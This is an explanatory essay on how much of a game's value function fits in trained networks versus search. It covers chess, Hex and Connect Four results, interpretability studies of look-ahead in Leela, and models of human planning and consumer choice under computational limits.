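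*Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes a small card game in which a program finds a winning move, if there is one, in about 12 milliseconds. Because the search is so fast, a database of positions would have little value, according to the paper.

In chess, looking up a position can replace a great deal of analysis. Lichess gives an example from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. It took about thirty years to establish that only one of Kasparov's options on move 66 would have held the draw. FinalGen, a program from 2012, was the first to settle the question, but it has to analyze each new position from scratch, while the eight-piece tables give the answer at once.

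Exact values may still add little to a program that already plays well. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Jouni Uski cites a test of 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one of which used six-piece tables. That copy won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference within the margin of error. Stockfish's search and approximate evaluations were apparently good enough in most of the endgames. The test measured only game results, so the copy without tables may have misjudged many positions where the error didn't change the result.

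### What a large table leaves open

The storage figures are upper limits. Böck's 89.6 GB is enough for quick answers about Connect Four, but a smaller circuit might give the same answers just as quickly. Tromp's 12 KB doesn't prove that one exists, because a search that takes seconds is much slower than following 50 questions.

The size of a decision diagram can be a poor guide to circuit size. A circuit can check all 69 possible lines of four on a 7×6 board with a few hundred gates, but a single decision diagram for the same rule would need so many nodes that Böck handled the lines one at a time. A diagram's size also depends on the choice of variables. A diagram of all the positions needs about 95 million nodes with two variables per square, but 60 million with Böck's more compact encoding.

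The rules and a solver are a much shorter description of the same tables, but the Connect Four solver has to run for two days before it returns any result.

The games that people have solved are also unusual. A Connect Four board fills up after 42 moves. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, which removes pieces quickly and limits the choice of moves. Chess as a whole has neither advantage, and Takizawa suspects that solving even its opening would take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

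A result for a single board size can't test the EXPTIME theorems, but results for several sizes come a little closer. Böck counted the positions of Connect Four on square boards:

| Board | Positions | Increase over the previous board |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 161,029 | — |
| 5×5 | 69,763,700 | 433 times |
| 6×6 | 69,173,028,785 | 992 times |
| 7×7 | 161,965,120,344,045 | 2,341 times |

From the 4×4 board to the 6×6 board, the number of positions rose about 430,000-fold, but the largest number of decision-diagram nodes that Böck's program needed at once to count them rose only about 3,500-fold. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had already proved that, with two variables per square, the effort of this kind of counting grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board. Their theorem applies only to decision diagrams, so other methods might scale better.

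Siefke (2026) computed the value of every position in Konane, a Hawaiian relative of checkers, on boards up to 6×6, and solved the opening on boards up to 7×7. On the 8×7 board, which has only seven more squares, the search was still unfinished after 21 days. Results from four board sizes show how suddenly a method can become impractical, but they can't establish how the amount of computation grows as boards keep getting larger.

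## Experiments with trained value networks

When a game is too large to solve, a program has to estimate the value of each position it considers, usually with a neural network. Experiments with these networks give some idea of how much of a value function fits into a fixed set of weights, and how much a program must still compute when it needs a value.

### Simulated robots

Zhu and colleagues followed their theorems about constant-depth circuits with a practical test on five standard tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of a simulated body. In four of the tasks, the agent makes a hopper, a walker, a "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant" move forward. In the fifth, it balances a pole on a cart.

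For each task, the researchers trained an agent with soft actor-critic, a common method that trains a policy together with a "critic", a network that estimates action values (Q-values). They then recorded the agent's movements and trained new, smaller networks to predict the next state, the reward or the critic's Q-value from the current state and action. The main networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. Others ranged from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 64 or two layers of 128.

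These quantities have different scales, so Zhu and colleagues used a relative error:

relative error = average of (prediction − target)² / average of target²

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the Q-value is 90 half the time and 110 otherwise, always predicting 100 gives an error of about 0.01.

In all five tasks, the error for Q was much larger than the errors for the next state and the reward. Zhu and colleagues plot the errors, averaged over five runs, but don't give them as numbers. They found the same pattern with the other network sizes.

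None of the target values were exactly Q*. The critic can underestimate, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a critic trained with a different method. They also ran the trained agent three times from each state and averaged the total rewards. This avoids the critic's bias, but it measures the value of the trained agent's policy, which may not be optimal. An average of three runs is also noisy, and the noise adds to the error for Q because no network can predict it.

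The design doesn't separate what a network can't represent from what it failed to learn. Zhu and colleagues define the error by the best possible network of each size, but they could measure only the networks that training found. In the main test, the target came from critic networks, apparently with two hidden layers of 256 units, so a moderately larger network could reproduce it exactly, given the right weights. The smaller networks may have lacked the capacity or needed better training.

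The choice of quantities may also explain part of the gap. A robot moves only slightly in one time step, so a network could often predict the next state fairly well by copying the present one, but copying doesn't help it predict Q. The results fit the theory, but they show only that Q was harder to fit for small networks trained in this way.

### Chess with and without search

Board games allow a different test, because the same network can play with or without a search. For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. To choose a move, AlphaZero normally runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation in the search follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a new one, estimates that position's value, and uses it to update the estimates for the moves that led there.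 AlphaZero then plays the move that the search tried most often.

Training pushes the policy output toward the search's choices and the value output toward the final result of the game. Some of what the search finds therefore ends up in the weights.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much strength remains without the search. They used a 2020 version of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. They also trained a network of their own, a transformer with 270 million parameters, to imitate Stockfish:

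| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value output only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

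Elo is a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. Search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points over the value output alone, which means an expected score of about 94% against the version without it. Even "value output only" includes a one-move search, because the program estimates the value of the position after each legal move and picks the best move.

The transformer's training data came from 10 million games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion estimated action values. This would have taken one processor about 24 years. The transformer receives a position and a move and predicts the chance of winning. It does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction.

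The transformer couldn't have memorized most of the answers. In an ordinary test set, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, and for the puzzles the share was 1.33%. The weights must therefore contain something that works for new positions. But the transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate.

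It reached a grandmaster-level Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people often resign lost positions while programs play on. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

The transformer had particular trouble finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the transformer could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Endgame tables avoid this problem by storing distances. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all five had a predicted chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The ratings therefore include a little help from search.

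Ruoss and colleagues also compared training methods with smaller networks of about 9 million parameters. Giving Stockfish ten times longer to label each move didn't improve the results on puzzles, so label accuracy was probably not the main limitation at this size. The number of layers mattered more. With the total number of parameters fixed, networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers all solved about 80%. This may be because some of the calculation has to happen in sequence, though shallow networks may also just be harder to train.

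In another comparison, networks that predicted values played about 250 points better than networks that predicted Stockfish's best move, even with the same number of training examples. However, the value networks rated every legal move before choosing, and their training data also included information about bad moves. The comparison therefore doesn't show which function would fit into a smaller network, and it doesn't contradict the idea that policies are easier to represent than value functions.

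### More strength from less computation

The 270-million-parameter transformer didn't mark the limit of what a network of its size can hold. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a network with 191 million parameters that plays better without search and needs far less computation. They set the older transformer's rating at 2299 again, so that the scales match:

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic operations per move |
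|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy output | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | Value after each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Older Leela network | Policy output | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Older Leela network | Value after each legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| Transformer from 2024 | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

With its policy output, Chessformer uses 56 times fewer operations per move than the 2024 transformer and has a rating 75 points higher, although each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points. It solves slightly fewer puzzles.

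Much of the improvement comes from a design that fits chess. Chessformer processes the 64 squares separately and adjusts the connections between them to suit the position. Opposite corners of the board are far apart, for example, but a bishop can cross between them in one move. In a test with small networks trained on the same data, this mechanism added 83 points compared with a simpler way of encoding the squares. The full networks also differ in training data, because Chessformer learned from games that Leela played against itself using search.

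Chessformer's two ratings in the table come from the same weights, with and without a one-move search. Estimating the value after each legal move takes about 20 times as much computation as using the policy output once, and adds 92 rating points. The same search adds 72 points for the older Leela network.

The gains from a better network and a deeper search can also add up. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer into the full Leela program, which uses search, Leela's strength rose by more than 100 points. Versions of Leela with such networks have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments. On a computer rating list from April 2026, cited in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had 3652 points and Leela 3444, both with search. These ratings use a different scale from the ones in the table.

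Some stored judgments can replace a very deep search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position with a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break through. A search may find only a material advantage at every depth it reaches. An earlier Chessformer network with 240 million parameters rated the position as a draw and found the only move that keeps the draw.

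### Exchanging training for search in Hex

Computation can go into training, which happens once, or into a search for every move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its rules stay the same on boards of any size, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

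Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. The versions played one another. The best ones also played MoHex, whose rating Jones set at zero, and did about as well as it did.

On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation could reduce the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, with no loss of playing strength. This held until the search had shrunk to a single position and could shrink no further. Suppose a program has used 10^16 operations for training and uses 10^9 for each move. With 10^17 operations of training, it could play equally well with about 7 × 10^7 per move. After roughly 100 million moves, the computation saved during play would equal the computation added in training.

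Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. A search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in all the positions that could arise.

The amount of training needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column, or about 120,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Over the same range, the number of ways to arrange black pieces, white pieces and empty cells on the board grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^34, so the networks must have learned something far more compact than a table of positions. But the growth in training is still exponential, and if it continued, a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much training as a 9×9 board. Jones needed just under three hours on one graphics card for 9×9, so the larger board would take around 100,000 years on the same card.

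"Perfect play" here means results in complete games. A network can match MoHex in games from the empty board and still misjudge positions that both would avoid.

Later studies partly confirmed the smooth growth that Jones found. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to Jones's results for smaller searches, and the formula accurately predicted the benefit of larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaZero's strength also grows predictably with network size and training in Connect Four and Pentago, at nearly the same rate in both games. But Neumann and Gros found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that in checkers and Oware, a game about capturing seeds, strength rose with network size at first and then fell.

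### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that plays without external search might still consider future moves inside its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every square of the board. Components called attention heads move information between squares.

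In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although the rook won't go there until two moves later. (Moves by both players count here, so the rook move is the third.)

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. They then used several tests:

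- Activation patching swaps in activations from a slightly different position. The researchers changed one detail, such as adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations on one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
- Ablation sets a connection to zero. One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, or from h4 to g6 in the example. Other heads connected squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between, and seemed to work out what a piece could do after the third move.
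- A probe is a small model that tries to read information from the activations, in this case the square of the third move.

| Test | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the third move's square in layer 10 | Log odds of the correct move fall by 1.88 on average | 0.55 for the most influential of the unrelated squares |
| Set one connection from the third move's square to the first to zero | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles | A much smaller effect from removing the head's other 4,095 connections |
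| Block the heads that match the third move's piece from using its square | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles | Little effect from blocking heads for other pieces |
| Predict the third move's square with a probe | 92% correct | 15% for a network with random weights |

A fall of 1.88 in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%, and a fall of 0.55 would reduce it to 37%. The probe shows only that the activations contain information about the future move, but the other tests show that Leela's choice depends on that information.

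This is good evidence of look-ahead in difficult puzzles, but the effect may be less general than it looks, because Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that the weaker network could solve, where simple rules of thumb might be enough. They also didn't work out Leela's full procedure or test whether it compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects varied greatly between types of puzzle, and probes identified the seventh move with low accuracy. Cruz also studied 609 positions where Leela had no clear preference between two good moves. Disrupting the activations on the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it was evaluating both. Cruz concludes that these tests can't settle whether the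 network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read a move from each layer of the same Leela network. The network played at about 1,000 Elo using moves read from halfway through, 1,670 using those from the next-to-last layer, and 2,268 using the final output. Yet in 8,648 difficult puzzles, the move read from an earlier layer was right and the final output was wrong. Many of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

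The tests by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. But the last layers favored safer moves, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved.

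The network's own value output usually disagreed with its choice of move. In 97% of the puzzles where the final output had dropped the solution, the value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move. Predicting the network's move from the value output alone would therefore have failed in those cases.

According to Sandmann and colleagues, other researchers have found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place.

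These findings are another reason why the number of weights is a poor guide to what a value network has learned. The weights may hold a short search procedure as well as judgments about positions. One such procedure can apply to an enormous number of positions, much like the short rule that some networks seemed to learn in the cellular-automaton experiments.

Unlike an external search, a search inside a network is also limited by the network's fixed number of layers. Cruz found that the seventh move was near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The endgame tables include a win that takes 1,034 half-moves, and a network without external search would have to judge most of a line that long without look-ahead.

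### Accuracy in rare positions

A strong player needs good values in the positions that come up in its games, but its values elsewhere can be poor. Neumann and Gros tested this in Connect Four by training AlphaZero networks of different sizes and checking their value outputs against exact values from a solver.

The researchers sorted the positions by how often they appeared in the networks' games. The frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common position appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Larger networks' estimates were closer to the exact values, but the errors tended to be larger for rarer positions.

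The networks were more accurate on common positions, presumably because they had seen them so often in training, even though these positions take longer to solve by search. Common positions come mostly from early in the game, when the most play is still to come, and the solver's computing time fell exponentially as positions became rarer. A solver's running time can therefore be a poor guide to where a trained network will make mistakes.

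Neumann and Gros explain the reversal in checkers and Oware in a similar way. In both, many games end in the same small set of positions, so some late positions are unusually common. The larger networks became more accurate on these but less accurate on early positions, which matter more for winning.

The choice of training positions can have a large effect. In one test by Ruoss and colleagues, a network solved 83% of the puzzles when trained on a set where every position was equally likely to appear, but only 50% when common positions appeared as often as they do in real games.

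Even good play may depend on only a small part of the value function. In those tests, the small networks with the best settings chose Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of positions, but their ranking of all the legal moves had a correlation of only about 0.26 with Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of the disagreement must come from moves that are almost equally good, and a player loses nothing by ranking two terrible moves in the wrong order. Still, winning games isn't enough to show that a network can reliably predict which of two arbitrary positions an optimal player would prefer.

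Nobody can measure the errors this way for full chess and Go, because the exact values of almost all positions are unknown. Ruoss and colleagues compared their predictions with Stockfish's estimates, and Monroe and colleagues used the results and choices of Leela's own search. If a network and Stockfish disagree about a position with 20 pieces, more search may make one estimate look more plausible, but there is no table of exact values to show which is right.

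## Studies of how people choose when optimal values are out of reach

Chess players usually want to win, so an observer knows their reward, but neither the players nor the observer can compute V* for most positions. Researchers have tested how well the goal of winning predicts players' moves, and how much a model of human thinking improves the predictions.

### Planning in a four-in-a-row game

Chess is hard to model in detail, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. The researchers' model of a player works as follows:

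1. It estimates the value of a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and adding up their weights.
2. It looks ahead along the line of play that currently seems best for both sides, estimates the new positions and updates the earlier estimates.
3. It drops moves that look bad, and so it sometimes misses a win.
4. It makes mistakes. Random noise changes the estimates, and before each move the model ignores some of the patterns at random, like a person who overlooks something.

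The researchers fitted the weights, the size of the search and the rate of mistakes separately for each person. In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit. The model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting, while a random guess among 20 empty squares would be right 5% of the time. The researchers also tried 22 other versions and found that the model needed the patterns, the search and the lapses of attention.

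In another experiment, 40 people played against computer opponents, then chose between two moves in a series of positions that the researchers had picked for their difficulty. The model, fitted only to their games, predicted 58.6% of these choices, where guessing would give 50%. It also predicted people better than an "oracle" that always makes an objectively correct move and picks at random if several are equally good. One likely reason is that people make mistakes. Another is that two winning moves have the same V*, although a person may strongly prefer one of them.

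To study practice, the researchers had 30 people play five sessions. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points between the first session and the last:

| Part of the model | Change with practice | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | About 0.26 moves deeper per session | +36 |
| Overlooked patterns | About 1.2 percentage points fewer per session | +46 |
| Accuracy of the quick estimates | Slightly lower | −7 |

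The three effects add up to about 75 points, so something else must account for the rest. In the first session, the quick estimates correlated at only about 0.53 with the objective values. These players improved by searching further and overlooking less, while their estimates stayed about as inaccurate as before. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, the estimates started out worse but improved, and so did planning depth.

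Planning depth here means the length of the line of moves that the model rates best for both players. It was typically four to six moves, which is more than players report. The figure may be too high, because the model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. With a rule that ends the search earlier, the estimated depth was lower but still rose with expertise, so the increase is better established than the depth itself.

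When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned deeper with more time but played no better. With more time they also overlooked more patterns, which may have canceled the benefit of deeper planning.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate about whether experts mainly recognize patterns or look further ahead. These abilities are hard to separate in this game. In a memory test, the better players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate more positions in the same time.

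Planning depth also depends on the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people collected gems in puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, a planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required best matched people's first attempts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people who are new to a game simulate it quickly and not very deeply. A model with one fixed depth could therefore be accurate for a person in one game but not in another.

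### Human moves in chess

Chess offers far more data, because Lichess publishes its users' games. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks similar to AlphaZero's but trained to predict human moves. Each network learned from players in one rating range and was most accurate for players near that range. Maia's lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This equaled the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela at any human level tested. Adding a tree search to Maia tended to make its predictions worse.

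*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. Monroe and colleagues built the newest version, Maia-3, with the same Chessformer design they used for Leela. In a test on 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The test left out the first moves of each game, which are easy to memorize, and positions after a player's clock had fallen below 30 seconds.

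*Matilda* (2026) gives accuracies by rating, measured on somewhat slower games than the ones Maia-3 learned from:

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

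Except in the top group, stronger players are easier to predict, perhaps partly because they agree more often on the best move. Maia-3 still fails to predict about two in five of their moves.

The optimal value of a chess position depends only on the position, if the position includes details such as castling rights and repetitions, but human moves depend on more than that. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially more accurately when it was also given the previous seven positions, perhaps because these contain clues about a player's plans. Giving it 31 earlier positions brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that predicted 47.6% of moves from the position alone and 55.2% when it was also given the game history and clock information.

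Information about the clock helps a model predict human chess moves most when players are short of time. A model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were almost out of time. Shuffling the model's information about time removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The comparison puts Maia-3 at a disadvantage because it had never trained on positions with so little time left, but the shuffling test shows that the new model uses the clock.

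No model could predict people's moves with 100% accuracy, because the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out. Nobody knows exactly how much of the remaining error comes from this randomness. For the four-in-a-row game, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses large networks to estimate how predictable people's moves can be, so that researchers can tell how much a simpler model could improve.

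### What purchases can reveal

An observer watching a shopper doesn't know the shopper's goal. Economists describe that goal with a utility function, which gives a number for how much the shopper likes each combination of goods. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an agent's behavior doesn't determine its reward, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

Finding the best affordable combination of products can be intractable. *The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) considers someone who wants devices that together can make calls, send email, play music and so on. Each product has some of these features and a price. Deciding whether the person can afford a set of products that covers all the features is NP-complete. The problem would be easy if the input listed the utility of every combination, just as an MDP is easier to solve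 when the input lists every state.

They also describe a man, John, who buys a coffee and a newspaper every morning and believes he can't afford a car. A friend, Mary, points out that the car would cost $99 a month, about as much as the coffee and newspapers, and he buys it. He already knew the prices but had never considered this combination. Checking a suggestion is much easier than finding one, so Gilboa and colleagues expect people to copy one another's purchases even when they have nothing to learn about the products.

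John's utility function didn't predict his purchases until Mary spoke to him. But economists normally infer utility functions from purchases. Could a record of purchases ever show that a consumer is maximizing a function that is intractable to maximize?

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that if any utility function fits a record of a consumer's purchases, so does one that an algorithm can maximize in strongly polynomial time. The number of arithmetic steps therefore doesn't depend on how large the prices are. Their shorter article, *Complexity and economics* (2011), adds that this function is easy to maximize for every budget, including those not in the record.

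A simple construction shows how this is possible. Suppose that goods come in whole units and that a consumer always wants more of everything, is never indifferent between two combinations and spends her whole budget:

- On Monday, apples and loaves cost $1 each. She has $4 and buys two of each.
- On Tuesday, an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $3. She has $4 and buys four apples.

On Monday she could have bought four apples, so she must prefer two of each. On Tuesday two of each would have cost $8. Her choices are consistent, and a simple rule reproduces them: buy two of each if possible, otherwise four apples if possible, and spend any remaining money on apples first and then loaves.

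The same rule works for longer records. If a record is consistent, someone can rank the purchases so that each one comes above all the others the consumer could have afforded at the time. She then buys the highest-ranked combination she can afford and spends what is left in a fixed order. This takes little computation even with thousands of goods, and it maximizes a utility function under which more is always better. If she had instead bought four apples on a day when two of each cost less, no such function, easy or hard to maximize, would fit her purchases.

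But a rule that fits the record may still mispredict the next purchase. With $5 on another day when everything costs $1, the rule would give three apples and two loaves, while the real consumer might want two apples and three loaves. Both choices are compatible with the record, so an observer can't use the theorem to decide between them.

The theorem also depends on the observer not knowing the utility function. In chess, the observer knows the reward, so a single move that throws away a won endgame shows that the player isn't maximizing it.

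### Other kinds of choices

The result changes when choices involve risk. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies agents who maximize expected utility and must choose in polynomial time from every menu of certain kinds, rather than only from a finite list of budgets.

For example, suppose an investor must choose between a certain $45 and a gamble for each of two assets. Both gambles depend on the same coin toss. The first pays $100 on heads, and the second pays $100 on tails. Taking both gambles guarantees $100, but if she dislikes risk and considers each decision separately, she may take the $45 twice and get only $90. Comparing all combinations of choices avoids this mistake, but with 300 assets there are 2^300 combinations.

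Camara proves that if sources of income are interchangeable, maximizing expected utility is NP-hard unless the utility function is a sum of separate terms, one for each source. An agent with such a function can make each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If she cares only about her total income, her utility function has this form only if she is indifferent to risk. So if P ≠ NP, a limit on computing time rules out some preferences here.

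If the parts are not assumed to be interchangeable, some decisions can be connected. For example, someone's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat may both depend on where they live. They can work out what to buy in each place and then choose the place. Camara shows, under a stronger assumption about how hard NP problems are, that tractable choices must have a limited structure of this kind.

For many goals, Camara also proves that an agent can't have all three: choices that take polynomial time, choices that are consistent with maximizing some expected utility, and a guaranteed fraction of the best possible payoff. An agent that gives up consistency can sometimes guarantee at least half of that payoff. Its choices would look irrational to an observer, even though they serve its goal better than any consistent choices it could compute in polynomial time. Inconsistent choices are therefore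 weak evidence that an agent has no stable goal.

It can also be hard for an observer to explain people's choices. Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the preferences that explain a set of choices is easy if the choices cover every possible menu and are consistent, but intractable for arbitrary collections of menus. In *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) warn that earlier ways of testing theories of limited rationality on incomplete data have a conceptual flaw, which can make choices seem to fit a theory when they don't.

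### Predicting the result without the moves

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it aren't. A passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city may not know which way the driver will turn at any junction, but can still expect to get there. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a world champion's moves but can expect the champion to beat an ordinary grandmaster.

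A commenter in the forum thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that coins behave like this too. Nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses about half will be heads, even though the coin isn't trying to achieve anything.

The two kinds of prediction rest on different knowledge, though. The forecast about the coin comes from the probabilities of the individual tosses, and if the first ten land heads, the later ones don't make up for it. The passenger's forecast relies on the driver's ability to correct for surprises. If a road is closed, the driver takes another one and still reaches the airport. Correcting for surprises doesn't require much intelligence. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say in advance exactly when the heating will switch on.

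Elo ratings forecast the result of a chess game from the results of earlier games, without any information about the moves. This requires knowing that both players want to win and knowing their relative strength, but it doesn't require V*.

The forecast can fail if the starting position favors one side. Two perfect Connect Four players are equally strong, so their ratings would predict an average score of 50% for each. But V* at the empty board is a win for the first player, so whoever moves first would win every game. Ratings work better in chess because the players are far from perfect and usually alternate colors.

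Such a forecast is also much less detailed than a value function. Someone who expects the champion to win may not know which of two positions the champion would prefer on move 20.

### Optimal values and an agent's own estimates

V* ranks states as an ideal agent would. A limited agent with the same reward ranks them by its own estimates, which can reverse the order of two states.

Suppose, for example, that cell 1 of the corridor now also ends the episode, with a reward of 0.3, while cell 5 still gives 1. With γ = 0.9, an ideal agent in cell 2 goes right, because 0.9³ = 0.729 is more than 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. An agent that can consider only three states at a time, including the present one, goes left, because it sees no reward in cells 2, 3 and 4. It values cell 1 correctly at 0.3, but it values cell 2 at 0.27, although V* there is 0.729. If it could consider one more state, it would see cell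 5 and agree with the ideal agent.

Both agents have the same reward, so knowing the reward isn't enough to predict which way they will go. The observer also needs to know how far ahead each one looks and what value it gives to states beyond that point. For example, if the short-sighted agent assumed that every unexplored path was worth 0.5, it would go right instead.

In *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods*, Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues model a market in which buyers with tight budgets and identical preferences demand different goods because they put different amounts of effort into finding the best combination.

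A limited agent can therefore be easier to predict than an ideal one. An observer who knows its method can run it with no more computation than the agent uses. In the modified corridor, this means looking at a few cells, even if the corridor has a million. For people, the method is hard to discover. Van Opheusden and colleagues could describe it with a short list of patterns and a simple search, but their model failed to predict most moves. Maia-3 fails less often in chess, but it needs millions of weights and a huge number of recorded games, and its predictions apply to people who play like the ones in those games.
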